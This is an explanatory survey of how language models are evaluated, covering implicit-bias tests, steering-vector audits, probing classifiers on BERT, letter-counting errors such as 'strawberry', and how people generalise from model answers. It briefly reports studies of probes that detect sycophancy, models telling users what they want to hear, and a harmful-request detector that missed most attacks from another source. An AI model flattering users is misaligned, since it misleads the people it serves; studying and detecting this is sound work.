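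The contrast in the table between "black" and African American surnames suggests the same thing. "Black" and "white" are also colours with old figurative meanings, so a model could pair "horrible" with "black" without processing "black" as a race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for this inside models. Models trained to avoid prejudice often failed to represent race internally, and their outputs then showed more stereotyping, presumably because nothing in the input triggered that training. The surnames are weak evidence on their own, however, because they included Johnson and Miller, which many Americans of both races share.

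Instructions can also change a model's score without changing its weights. When Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat people of all groups equally, its average score fell from 0.40 to 0.24, but whatever associations the weights encoded were still there.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested a related intervention, letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. For each of the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias, they ran the test 50 times per model and condition.

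| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because it compares a single model with reasoning switched on and off. The OpenAI row compares two models that may differ in other ways, and for Llama the researchers could only add an instruction to think step by step.

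Reasoning had its largest effect on the pairing of race with guilt, then on gender with careers. It had almost no effect on skin tone or weight, where the options were words such as "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin", which have many uses that aren't about people. This is roughly what one would expect if the models lowered their scores by recognising a stereotype and avoiding it.

Apsel and Jones then tested words with no social content. "Cause" is neutral in itself but tends to appear near words such as "damage", while "restore" tends to appear near words such as "health". The models paired "cause" and similar words with unpleasant terms more often than chance, and reasoning made no significant difference. If reasoning had weakened the use of word associations in general, these scores should have fallen as well. More likely, the models still had the social associations but stopped acting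 on them in this task.

A word-pairing score thus seems to measure both whether a model encodes an association and how it handles the request. The model needs the association to produce the stereotyped answer, so a consistently high score is good evidence that the association is encoded. A low score may mean only that the model recognised the test. Bai and colleagues do not want every model to score zero, because a model without the associations could not detect stereotypes in other people's text.

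Changing the format might separate the two. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) builds a network from the words a model associates with one another and simulates how activity would spread through it from one concept to another. The same procedure works on people's associations, so models and people can be compared directly, which the pairing score does not allow. The model also doesn't have to choose between two groups, so the task is less like a puzzle.

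### Patients competing for one appointment

Someone worried about a particular use of a model can test the model's decisions in that use instead of its word associations. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, using seven models in English and Spanish. In the word test, the models tended to pair negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", especially words about appearance, risk and truthfulness. The same models showed no bias when the researchers asked them directly.

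The researchers then had each model assign a medical appointment to one of two invented patients, one transgender and one cisgender. They presented each of 100 pairs in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. The OpenAI and Gemini models gave transgender patients more of the appointments for HIV tests, other sexually transmitted infections and mental health. Most models gave cisgender patients more of the appointments for gynaecology and breast care.

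The word scores pointed the same way in most categories, so nobody could have predicted this pattern from them. Hirsch and colleagues think transgender patients' higher chance of getting a mental health appointment reflects an assumption that transgender people are ill, though it may look like an advantage. They reject a possible defence of the gynaecology result, that most gynaecology patients are cisgender women, because a transgender man who needs the appointment needs it just as much. When they gave both patients equally urgent symptoms, the gaps narrowed but did not disappear. Asking for an explanation narrowed the gaps in gynaecology and prostate care but not for infections or mental health.

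### Changing the vectors instead of the words

The usual output test for discrimination changes "male" to "female" in an application and checks whether the decision changes. It can miss a model that ignores the explicit label but responds to other signs of gender, such as a first name. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) looks for dependence on gender by changing the activations directly, which requires access to the model's internals.

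To audit a model for gender bias, researchers first run it on text that ranges from strongly feminine to strongly masculine and calculate a direction in its activations that tracks the difference. For each loan application, they remove any explicit mention of gender, move the activation to a neutral point along that direction, and add the gender vector multiplied by a chosen number, λ. If activations had two coordinates and gender lay along the second, with 0 as neutral and a gender vector of (0, 2), an activation of (4, 3) would first become (4, 0). Adding the vector would then change it to (4, −2) at λ = −1 or (4, 2) at λ = 1. The rest of the model runs as usual. The audit score is the slope of the output against λ, so a model whose output doesn't depend on gender should score about zero.

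One of their tasks used 1,000 applicant profiles from a German credit dataset. A negative number in the table means the model was that many percentage points less likely to rate women a bad credit risk.

| Model | Changing the stated gender | Steering the activations | Strongly gendered first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
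| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

The sizes in the second and third columns aren't directly comparable, because a slope per unit of λ is a different quantity from a gap between two groups, so the last column is important. After finding a large effect in Llama by steering, Cyberey and colleagues added first names to the profiles and tested the model without steering. They found a large gap there too. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, the gap with names was in the same direction as the steering effect and opposite to the gap with stated gender. But Llama's gap shrank from 4.26 points to 1.26 once the test included names for which up to a tenth of bearers are of the other sex, so the gap would be much smaller for many real applicants.

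Adding a vector might disturb more than gender, so Cyberey and colleagues checked how much of the variation in each model's ratings came from factors such as credit history and length of employment. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. The method still assumes that gender or race lies along a single direction, which may be false for some concepts and models. On simulated university admissions and medical questions, both kinds of test found little bias, so steering does not always produce high bias scores.

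A simulated court case gave a less clear result. The models convicted or acquitted a defendant based on one quoted utterance, in either African American or mainstream English. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American English at a rate 2.9 points higher. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the rate was 14.7 points lower for Black defendants. Steering towards the Black end of the race vector gave a score of 19.7 in the direction of more convictions, but a second race vector, calculated from different texts, gave only 4.6. The two vectors had effects in the same direction, unlike the two output tests. Names had confirmed the steering effect for credit, but here no ordinary input confirmed an effect as large as 19.7, so an auditor would have no good basis for quoting that figure.

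## Looking for grammar in BERT's vectors

Cyberey and colleagues tested models by changing their activations. A more common method leaves the activations unchanged and trains a probe to predict a known property from them. Probes became standard in research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned mainly by filling in hidden words in ordinary text, without labels for nouns or subjects. It still did so well on language tasks that researchers wondered whether it had picked up grammar. They could not tell by looking at its activations, because even the smaller version of BERT computes 768 numbers for every token at each of its 12 layers.

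The method is slightly older than BERT. In the critical survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov traces it to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on ordinary word vectors, and names opacity as a main motive for the work that followed.

### Building a probe

To test whether BERT's vectors encode parts of speech, we first need text in which people have labelled every word's part of speech. A common choice is the Penn Treebank, which has about 40,000 training sentences and 45 labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. We run BERT on each sentence and save the vector it computes for each word at one layer. We then train a classifier to predict each word's label from its vector, keeping BERT's weights fixed, and count how many labels the classifier gets right in sentences it did not see in training.

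The simplest classifier, a linear probe, has one list of weights per label and picks the label whose weights have the highest dot product with the vector. Say the weights are (1, −1) for nouns and (−1, 1) for verbs, and BERT gives "run" the vector (3, 1) in "a run" and (1, 3) in "they run". For "a run", the noun score is 2 and the verb score is −2. The scores are reversed for "they run", so the probe labels both correctly. Researchers usually keep probes this small so that the probes do not "dig" for information, as *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) puts it.

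### Syntax trees as distances

Grammar also links words to each other. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from the Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the chef is out of food, even though the sentence contains the words "the store was out of food". A syntax tree records this by linking "was" to "chef". Without the small words, the tree is the chain was–chef–ran–store, so "store" is three links away from "was" even though the two words are next to each other in the sentence.

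Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for syntax trees in BERT's vectors. Their probe learns a linear transformation of the vectors after which the squared distance between two words should equal the number of links between them in the tree. Squared distances suit trees because each link can be a step of length 1 in a new direction. For example, if "was" links to "chef", "chef" to "ran" and "ran" to "store", the words can be placed at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the squared distances from "was" to the other three are 1, 2 and 3. For a new sentence, a program joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and the score is the share of its links that match a tree drawn by a person.

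| What the tree is based on | Links placed correctly |
|---|---|
| ELMo (an older language model), word vectors without context | 26.8% |
| Joining each word to the next, without vectors | 48.9% |
| An untrained network with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| Larger version of BERT, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network is the most useful comparison because it also mixes information from the whole sentence but has not learned how to do so. BERT's lead of almost 23 points therefore comes from its training, which included no syntax trees. The information was also compact, since the probe did as well when it compressed each vector to 64 or 128 numbers as when it kept all 1,024.

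The probe was trained on parse trees and BERT was not, so Hewitt claims only, in a post for the Stanford NLP Group, that BERT encodes syntax in a form that this probe can extract. The probe may also rely on what words mean, for example that a chef is more likely than a store to run out of food. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tested this with grammatical sentences made of invented words. On one probe, the average score for BERT and similar models fell by 15.4 points, and on another, BERT's lead over a baseline shrank by 53%. The probes' reliance on meaning probably explains part of these drops, but the invented words were also new to the models, which may have computed worse vectors for them.

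### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe trained on many thousands of labelled words could also memorize each word's part of speech, learning that "the" is a determiner and "of" a preposition. It would then only need to identify the word from its vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a vector preserves all of its input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it.

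They measured this with control tasks. For parts of speech, a program gives every word in the vocabulary a random label out of the 45 and uses that label wherever the word occurs, so "run" might get label 12 in both "a run" and "they run". Knowing grammar is no help here. The probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

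If a probe labels 95 of 100 test words correctly on the real task and 90 on the control task, its selectivity is 5 points. A probe with scores of 94 and 60 has a selectivity of 34 points. The second probe is slightly less accurate on the real task, but its result is better evidence about the vectors because it did much worse when the labels were meaningless.

Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo rather than BERT. In this table, a hidden layer is an intermediate step that lets a probe combine coordinates in more complicated ways.

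| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point in accuracy over the linear one and memorises far more. Its mistakes also suggest that it computed some of the labels itself instead of reading them from the vectors. It tended to label "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the treebank labels it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them.

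Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network. By accuracy alone, training seemed to have added almost nothing to the second layer, but that layer's selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network. Words are harder to recognise from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on grammar to reach the same accuracy.

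Researchers still use control tasks. Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline in their 2026 survey, and *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that probes on BERT and two versions of a Llama model did much worse on random labels than on real ones in all five tasks. But selectivity is hard to compare between tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for the length and depth of grammatical links at every stage of training. These properties depend mostly on the rest of the sentence, so memorising a label for each word was easier than predicting them. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, which suggests that the models were learning something relevant.

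Researchers also disagree about whether probes should be simple. According to Belinkov, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information a vector contains. On that view, a positive result is hardly surprising. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. But BERT can make that information easier to extract, and a simple probe tests whether it has.

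### Encoded but not used

A control task cannot show whether the model itself uses what the probe found. A system that reads only the first coordinate of each vector gives the same output for (4, 3) and (4, −3), but a probe can tell them apart perfectly from the second coordinate, so the vectors encode a property that the system does not use. Belinkov reports that this can happen in trained models. He, Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task, and probes could still recover it.

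In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which properties BERT uses by deleting them from its vectors and measuring how its word predictions changed. To delete a property, they trained a linear probe to predict it, then removed each vector's component along the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes trained on what remained, until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Because deleting any directions may damage the predictions, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

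They first did this in BERT's last layer without hiding any words. BERT only had to reproduce a word in its input, which it did 94% of the time before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
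| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases quite well, yet removing this information from the vectors did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for prediction was only 0.085, although six cases are too few to estimate it precisely. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one.

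When they hid the target word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting the word from 57% to 33%, compared with 55% after random deletion. The errors were consistent with a loss of grammatical information. In the sentences they inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

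### Damage from the deletion itself

The table's first row shows that the procedure can delete too much. It removed 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers to delete grammatical relations, and removing 738 random directions was almost as destructive. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a more exact method, found that the original procedure can also delete too little, since part of speech was still recoverable after 20 rounds.

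Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely partly on a feature that merely correlates with the property, even if the property's own features would allow 100% accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the correlated feature too.

Suppose the first coordinate of a person's vector encodes profession and the second encodes gender, and a system predicts profession from the sign of the first coordinate. It predicts the same profession for (1, 2) and (1, −2). Because profession and gender are correlated in the training data, a probe trained to predict gender learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing the components along that direction changes the vectors to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The first coordinates now have opposite signs, so the system predicts different professions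 for the two people, and its accuracy falls. A researcher using amnesic probing would take this as evidence that the system had been using gender, even though it used only the first coordinate.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the six properties and compared the original method with two newer ones. One of these, mean projection, deletes only one direction per label, calculated from the average vectors. The table gives BERT's accuracy after the deletions. The words were again visible, and accuracy again started at 94%.

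| Property | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion in two of the three cases, so those results don't show whether BERT uses the property. Mean projection gives much better evidence that it does, because random deletion on that scale barely affected BERT. But the effect is far smaller than it first appeared. Deleting grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points, compared with 87 in the original study.

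Another approach replaces a property instead of deleting it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) took sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", hid the verb from BERT, and changed the subject's encoded number from singular to plural. They then trained separate probes to measure how complete the change was and how well it preserved another property, and combined the two scores with a harmonic mean. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give 2 × 0.27/1.2 = 0.45, so a thorough change still scores low if it damages the other property. No method was reliable at every layer, but replacement was far more reliable than deletion. They did not test mean projection, and because they judged the changes with probes, their check shares some of probing's weaknesses.

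### What a controlled probe can still show

When a probe outperforms its controls, the vectors contain information in a form that a model of its kind can extract. Belinkov thinks this supports relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, but not absolute claims about the quality of the vectors. Extractable information also matters to anyone who stores or shares vectors. If a simple probe can predict customers' gender from a shop's vectors, anyone who obtains the vectors can predict it too, even if the shop's own system doesn't use gender.

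In some recent models, information can be recovered from the vectors but has little influence on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested four models and recovered a concept's broader category from all of them. In one, Qwen3 14B, changing the directions involved had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

A model may still be able to do something when a probe for it fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe for the colour of an object had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% of the time on one Llama model, but a control probe did so 88% of the time. The same control ruled out apparent successes on all six models. Yet most of those models could name the colours when the researchers added a suitable vector to their activations.

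### Two failed attempts in Hamburg

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues at the University of Hamburg wanted to find out how language models represent abstraction, for example that a Labradoodle is a dog. In *LLMs Explain't* (January 2026), they described how two standard methods had failed.

The Hamburg group started with attention weights, which determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. Researchers often take a high weight between "Labradoodle" and "dog" as a sign that the model relates the two words. This assumes that the vector at each position still represents the original word in later layers. The group found that by the middle layers, each vector had become a mixture of several positions. The attention diagrams still looked linguistically sensible after the group shuffled the word vectors or added noise, so a plausible diagram is poor evidence of a relation. They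 give no figures for this part.

In their other attempt, which was closer to probing, they trained models to predict the properties people had listed for everyday concepts, using BERT's input vectors for those concepts. On a list of 541 concepts and 2,526 properties, the score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the list from itself gave only 0.27, so the score seemed close to the maximum possible. Yet when they shuffled the properties, the score was still 0.10, with a maximum of 0.13.

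The shuffled lists scored 0.10, well below the real lists' 0.25, although Abdelhalim and colleagues write that the scores were nearly the same. In a more convincing test, they replaced each concept's correct category with a random one, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. The overall score therefore cannot be used to answer the group's original question about abstraction, though the vectors may still contain categories, since the other properties stayed the same.

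### When counting words works as well

Random labels also don't rule out that a classifier could predict the correct label directly from the text. A review that contains "terrible" is probably negative, and a program can learn this without a language model. Researchers therefore increasingly train a second classifier on the text alone, typically using word counts weighted toward rare words.

How good a probe looks can depend heavily on what it is compared with. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) tested a probe that had to choose between ten emotions. It was right 63.6% of the time, 53 points more than a probe trained on shuffled labels, which scored 10.6%, about what guessing would give. But it was only 9 points better than using word counts alone, which reached 54.6%.

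Probes sometimes barely outperform classifiers that see only the text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model tells users what they want to hear, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, a classifier based on word counts scored 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe. The gap was 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), the probe was better overall, but a text-only classifier slightly beat it at recognising when a model was breaking a problem into parts, because models tend to use stock phrases for this.

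If a probe predicts a property equally well from BERT's vectors and from the words alone, the vectors may well encode that property, since the model computed them from the text. But the probe's score is not evidence that the model has computed anything beyond what the probe could get from the words.

Other probes clearly pass this test. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a score of 0.97 for a probe and 0.83 for word counts, which cannot handle phrases such as "not bad". *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 deliberately misleading queries to test whether probes could identify the capabilities a query requires. A probe on a Llama model got all three parts of the answer right in 60% of cases, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only methods.

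A good score on one dataset may still not carry over to another. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained a probe to detect harmful requests from the activations of a small Gemma model. The probe was 98.8% accurate on requests from the same source as its training data, but caught only 7.5% of the harmful requests in another collection.

### What a careful study now includes

Belinkov advises researchers to specify the model, data and property they are testing, and to set lower and upper bounds for the probe's score. The lower bound now has to include a classifier that sees only the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internals only to the extent that it beats both that classifier and a baseline that always guesses the most common answer.

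The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used activations from different points in a model's written reasoning to predict whether the model would succeed. A probe could do this just by detecting how far along the reasoning was. For the control, the researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 of their main probes still did better than the control.

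Small differences between scores may be due to chance, because training a probe usually involves some randomness. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, trained each probe 50 times and treated two average scores as different only if their 99% confidence intervals did not overlap. They also trained probes on random vectors to see how well a probe could score just by learning how common each label is.

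Researchers who claim that the model uses a property also need an intervention. They have to check that the intervention changed the property, and compare its effect with that of an equally large random change. Researchers who only compare how easily the same information can be extracted from two layers don't need to do this, and Belinkov doesn't ask for every control in every study.

Researchers have built probes for spelling as well as grammar, but even with these controls, each probe can detect only a property that they chose in advance and had labelled examples of. Newer methods try to avoid this restriction by describing activations in sentences.

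## How many letters r are in strawberry

In August 2024 it became popular to test chatbots by asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". ChatGPT and some of its rivals answered two instead of three. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collected examples, including one from a user who shows the screenshot to everyone who mentions using AI. Some commenters drew broad conclusions from the mistake. One wrote that language models are exactly as intelligent as Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s, and another that they have no mechanism for representing knowledge. One reader got correct counts for "raspberry" and "loganberry", while another got GPT-3.5 to raise its count from one to seven, one r at a time.

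One commenter defended the answer, arguing that people who ask this question in real life probably want to know whether the word ends in "-bery" or "-berry", and that "two" is helpful to them. But most users treated the question as a test, which is appealing because it takes seconds and anyone can check the result. They inferred from the failure that the model doesn't know how the word is spelled, and often also that it can't be trusted with anything harder. Researchers have since studied both inferences.

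### Tokens

A language model receives tokens, not letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, and the model looks up one vector for each. Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which, according to a University of New Mexico guide, starts from single bytes (for English, single characters) and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together. Suppose the training text contains "berry" five times, "her" four times, "merry" twice and "dry" once. The most common pair is e and r, with 11 occurrences, so "er" becomes a token. The next merges produce "ry" (8 occurrences), "erry" (7) and "berry" (5). After these four merges, "berry" is a single token with its own row in the table of vectors, and that row starts out random like any other, with nothing to indicate that "berry" has two r's.

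*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Capitalizing a word, or putting a space or bracket before it, can change its tokens. The word "apple" occurs in 11 tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary, and the model has to learn the spelling of each from clues in the training text.

If missing letters are the problem, supplying them should help. Rabe and colleagues trained two small language models on the same text, and in one of them they mixed a vector for each of a token's first 16 bytes into the token's embedding. When asked about "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the modified one answered 3. On 2,450 counting questions about other words, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. The modified model still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong, so tokens are only part of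 the explanation, at least for models this small, which also have to learn to count.

### Probing for letters

Probes offer a more direct test of whether the vectors contain the spelling. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) first asked four models of about seven billion parameters to spell out single tokens. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of them correctly, and Amber, the weakest model, 59%. They then trained separate probes to predict each of a token's first five letters from its embedding. For three of the models, the probe identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later position. For Amber, even the first letter was hard to recover.

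If a token's embedding lacks most of its letters but the model can still spell it, the model must get the missing letters from somewhere else. Hiraoka and Inui probed the model's activations just before it wrote each letter. The probe's accuracy dipped in the middle layers and then rose sharply. In Llama 3, the rise came a little before the halfway point. By the last layer, the probe was as accurate as the model's own spelling, as expected when the model has nearly chosen its next letter. The rise in earlier layers is therefore more informative about stored knowledge than the results from the last layers, which are weak evidence.

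Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, tried to separate what a model stores about a word from what it produces when asked. They tested 16 open models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on eleven character tasks. To measure what the model stores, they probed the tokens of a word such as "cat" in the sentence "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", with no request for information about its letters. To measure what it produces when asked, they probed the last token of a prompt such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". They compared both results with a word-only baseline, the best score a simple program could get from facts such as the word's length and its unordered set of letters.

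In all 16 models, the word's own tokens encoded its first, last and most frequent letters. For the last letter, the probe beat the baseline by 31 points on average. About 70% of the stored signal was already in the token embedding, before the model did any processing. This share was 73% for the last letter and 82% for the most frequent one, but only 53–56% for the first. Larger models did not reliably store more.

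Asking the question added a second signal at the end of the prompt, and this one did grow with model size. In the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, a probe for the last letter scored 26 points above the baseline at the end of the prompt, compared with 31 on the word itself. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it scored 43 points above the baseline at the end of the prompt, compared with 34 on the word. The growth came entirely from the later layers. For the last letter, most of the effect depended on asking about that letter, since a different spelling question about the same word added almost nothing. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the later layers compute something new or put existing information into a form that a simple probe can read.

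These results need not contradict Hiraoka and Inui's, because the two papers measure different things. Suppose the baseline accuracy is 20%, the best probe on the word's tokens reaches 50%, and a probe on the embedding reaches 41%. The embedding then has 21 of the 30 points above the baseline, or 70% of the stored signal, although its probe still gets most of the letters wrong. So the embedding can contain a large share of the signal even if it holds only part of the spelling.

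The newer study's method probably also overstates how much spelling the embeddings contain. Acharya and colleagues kept the test words out of the probe's training data, but not the tokens that make up those words. As they acknowledge, a probe that has seen "blueberry" may have learned that the token "berry" ends in y, and can use this for "strawberry" without reading any spelling from the vector. Hiraoka and Inui tested their embedding probes on tokens the probes had never seen. They found that a linear probe could not extract the letters at all, so they used a more flexible one. Their result is the better guide to what the embeddings contain.

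### Wrong answers with the right count inside

A model may encode the count and still give the wrong answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave twelve open models 10,000 counting questions whose answers were 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Most did about as well as random guessing. The basic Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet probes on the word's last token recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, including for questions that the model got wrong. The researchers converted the activations at each layer into a provisional answer and traced the error to the last layers. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the final layer raised the probability of the usual answer, 1, by about 30%.

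The 80% is probably too high as a measure of counting. Datta and colleagues used no control task because the probe could not have memorised words it had never seen. But it could still have used shortcuts such as word length. They took equal numbers of words for each count, and a word with three e's is usually longer than a word with one. Acharya and colleagues had made the same choice in their first counting task, and found that length alone predicted the answer 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. Only 2 of their 16 models beat the word-only baseline on that task. When they rebuilt it so that length, repeated letters and the choice of letter did not help predict the answer, 14 did. This suggests that many models do encode something about the count, though less clearly than the first figures suggested.

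A model can even write down the right evidence and then contradict it. Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came* quotes a user's comment from an online discussion, with a reply in which ChatGPT places the r's in positions 3, 8 and 9 and concludes that there are two. The blog warns that such examples may be fake, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, documents the same kind of error. It examines 132 cases in which a model, usually one of the smallest, failed at a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

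### Right answers without stored spelling

Correct answers are just as hard to interpret. A model that always answers 1 is right on a third of Datta and colleagues' questions. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (Legoktm, 2024) demonstrates that ChatGPT can also write a short program that counts the letters and report the result. For that answer, the model has to copy the word correctly into the program, but its vectors need not contain the count.

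Or the model may have learned the answer to this question. In April 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that "At long last" it could count the r's in "strawberry". Users replied with "cranberry", which also has three. A reporter for TechRadar (2026) tried both words, got three for "strawberry" and two for "cranberry", and suspected a fix for specific cases. Rabe and colleagues had published screenshots that January as evidence that companies train models on the question. This is plausible, since by then the internet was full of the right answer. But one try on each word isn't enough to tell whether the model had memorised the answer or had an unreliable skill that happened to work once.

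### From one answer to an opinion of the whole model

If a wrong answer is weak evidence of what a model stores about spelling, it is even weaker evidence of what the model stores about medicine or law. People still generalise from such answers, and Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They define a human generalization function, which takes a question and the model's answer to it and returns a person's belief that the model will get another question right. In their survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections and covered subjects from chemistry to moral philosophy.

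For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. The researchers therefore trained BERT to predict which pairs would change beliefs and mostly showed participants those, until they had 18,972 examples. BERT's predictions for random pairs suggest that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted probabilities of 0.46 and 0.32.

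A more capable model can perform worse in practice if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model fail at everything else gives it only arithmetic problems, and it answers them all correctly. A user who sees the second model succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus may give it problems in all three subjects. If the subjects come up equally often, it gets a third of the problems wrong.

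To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs, as predicted by BERT, matched the model's actual answers. When mistakes mattered little, so that a user would rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When the user required 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best, 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

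The reversal does appear in the data, but it is small. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 mean that people gave both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. People were about equally overconfident in every model tested, and the survey is better evidence for that than for a special problem with large models. All eight models are also old by now.

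Other experiments suggest why people misjudge AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are hard for AI, so they treat a failure on an easy task as highly informative about how the AI will do on other tasks. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Both findings fit the reaction to "strawberry", since a person who could not count the letters in a word would probably be bad at algebra too.

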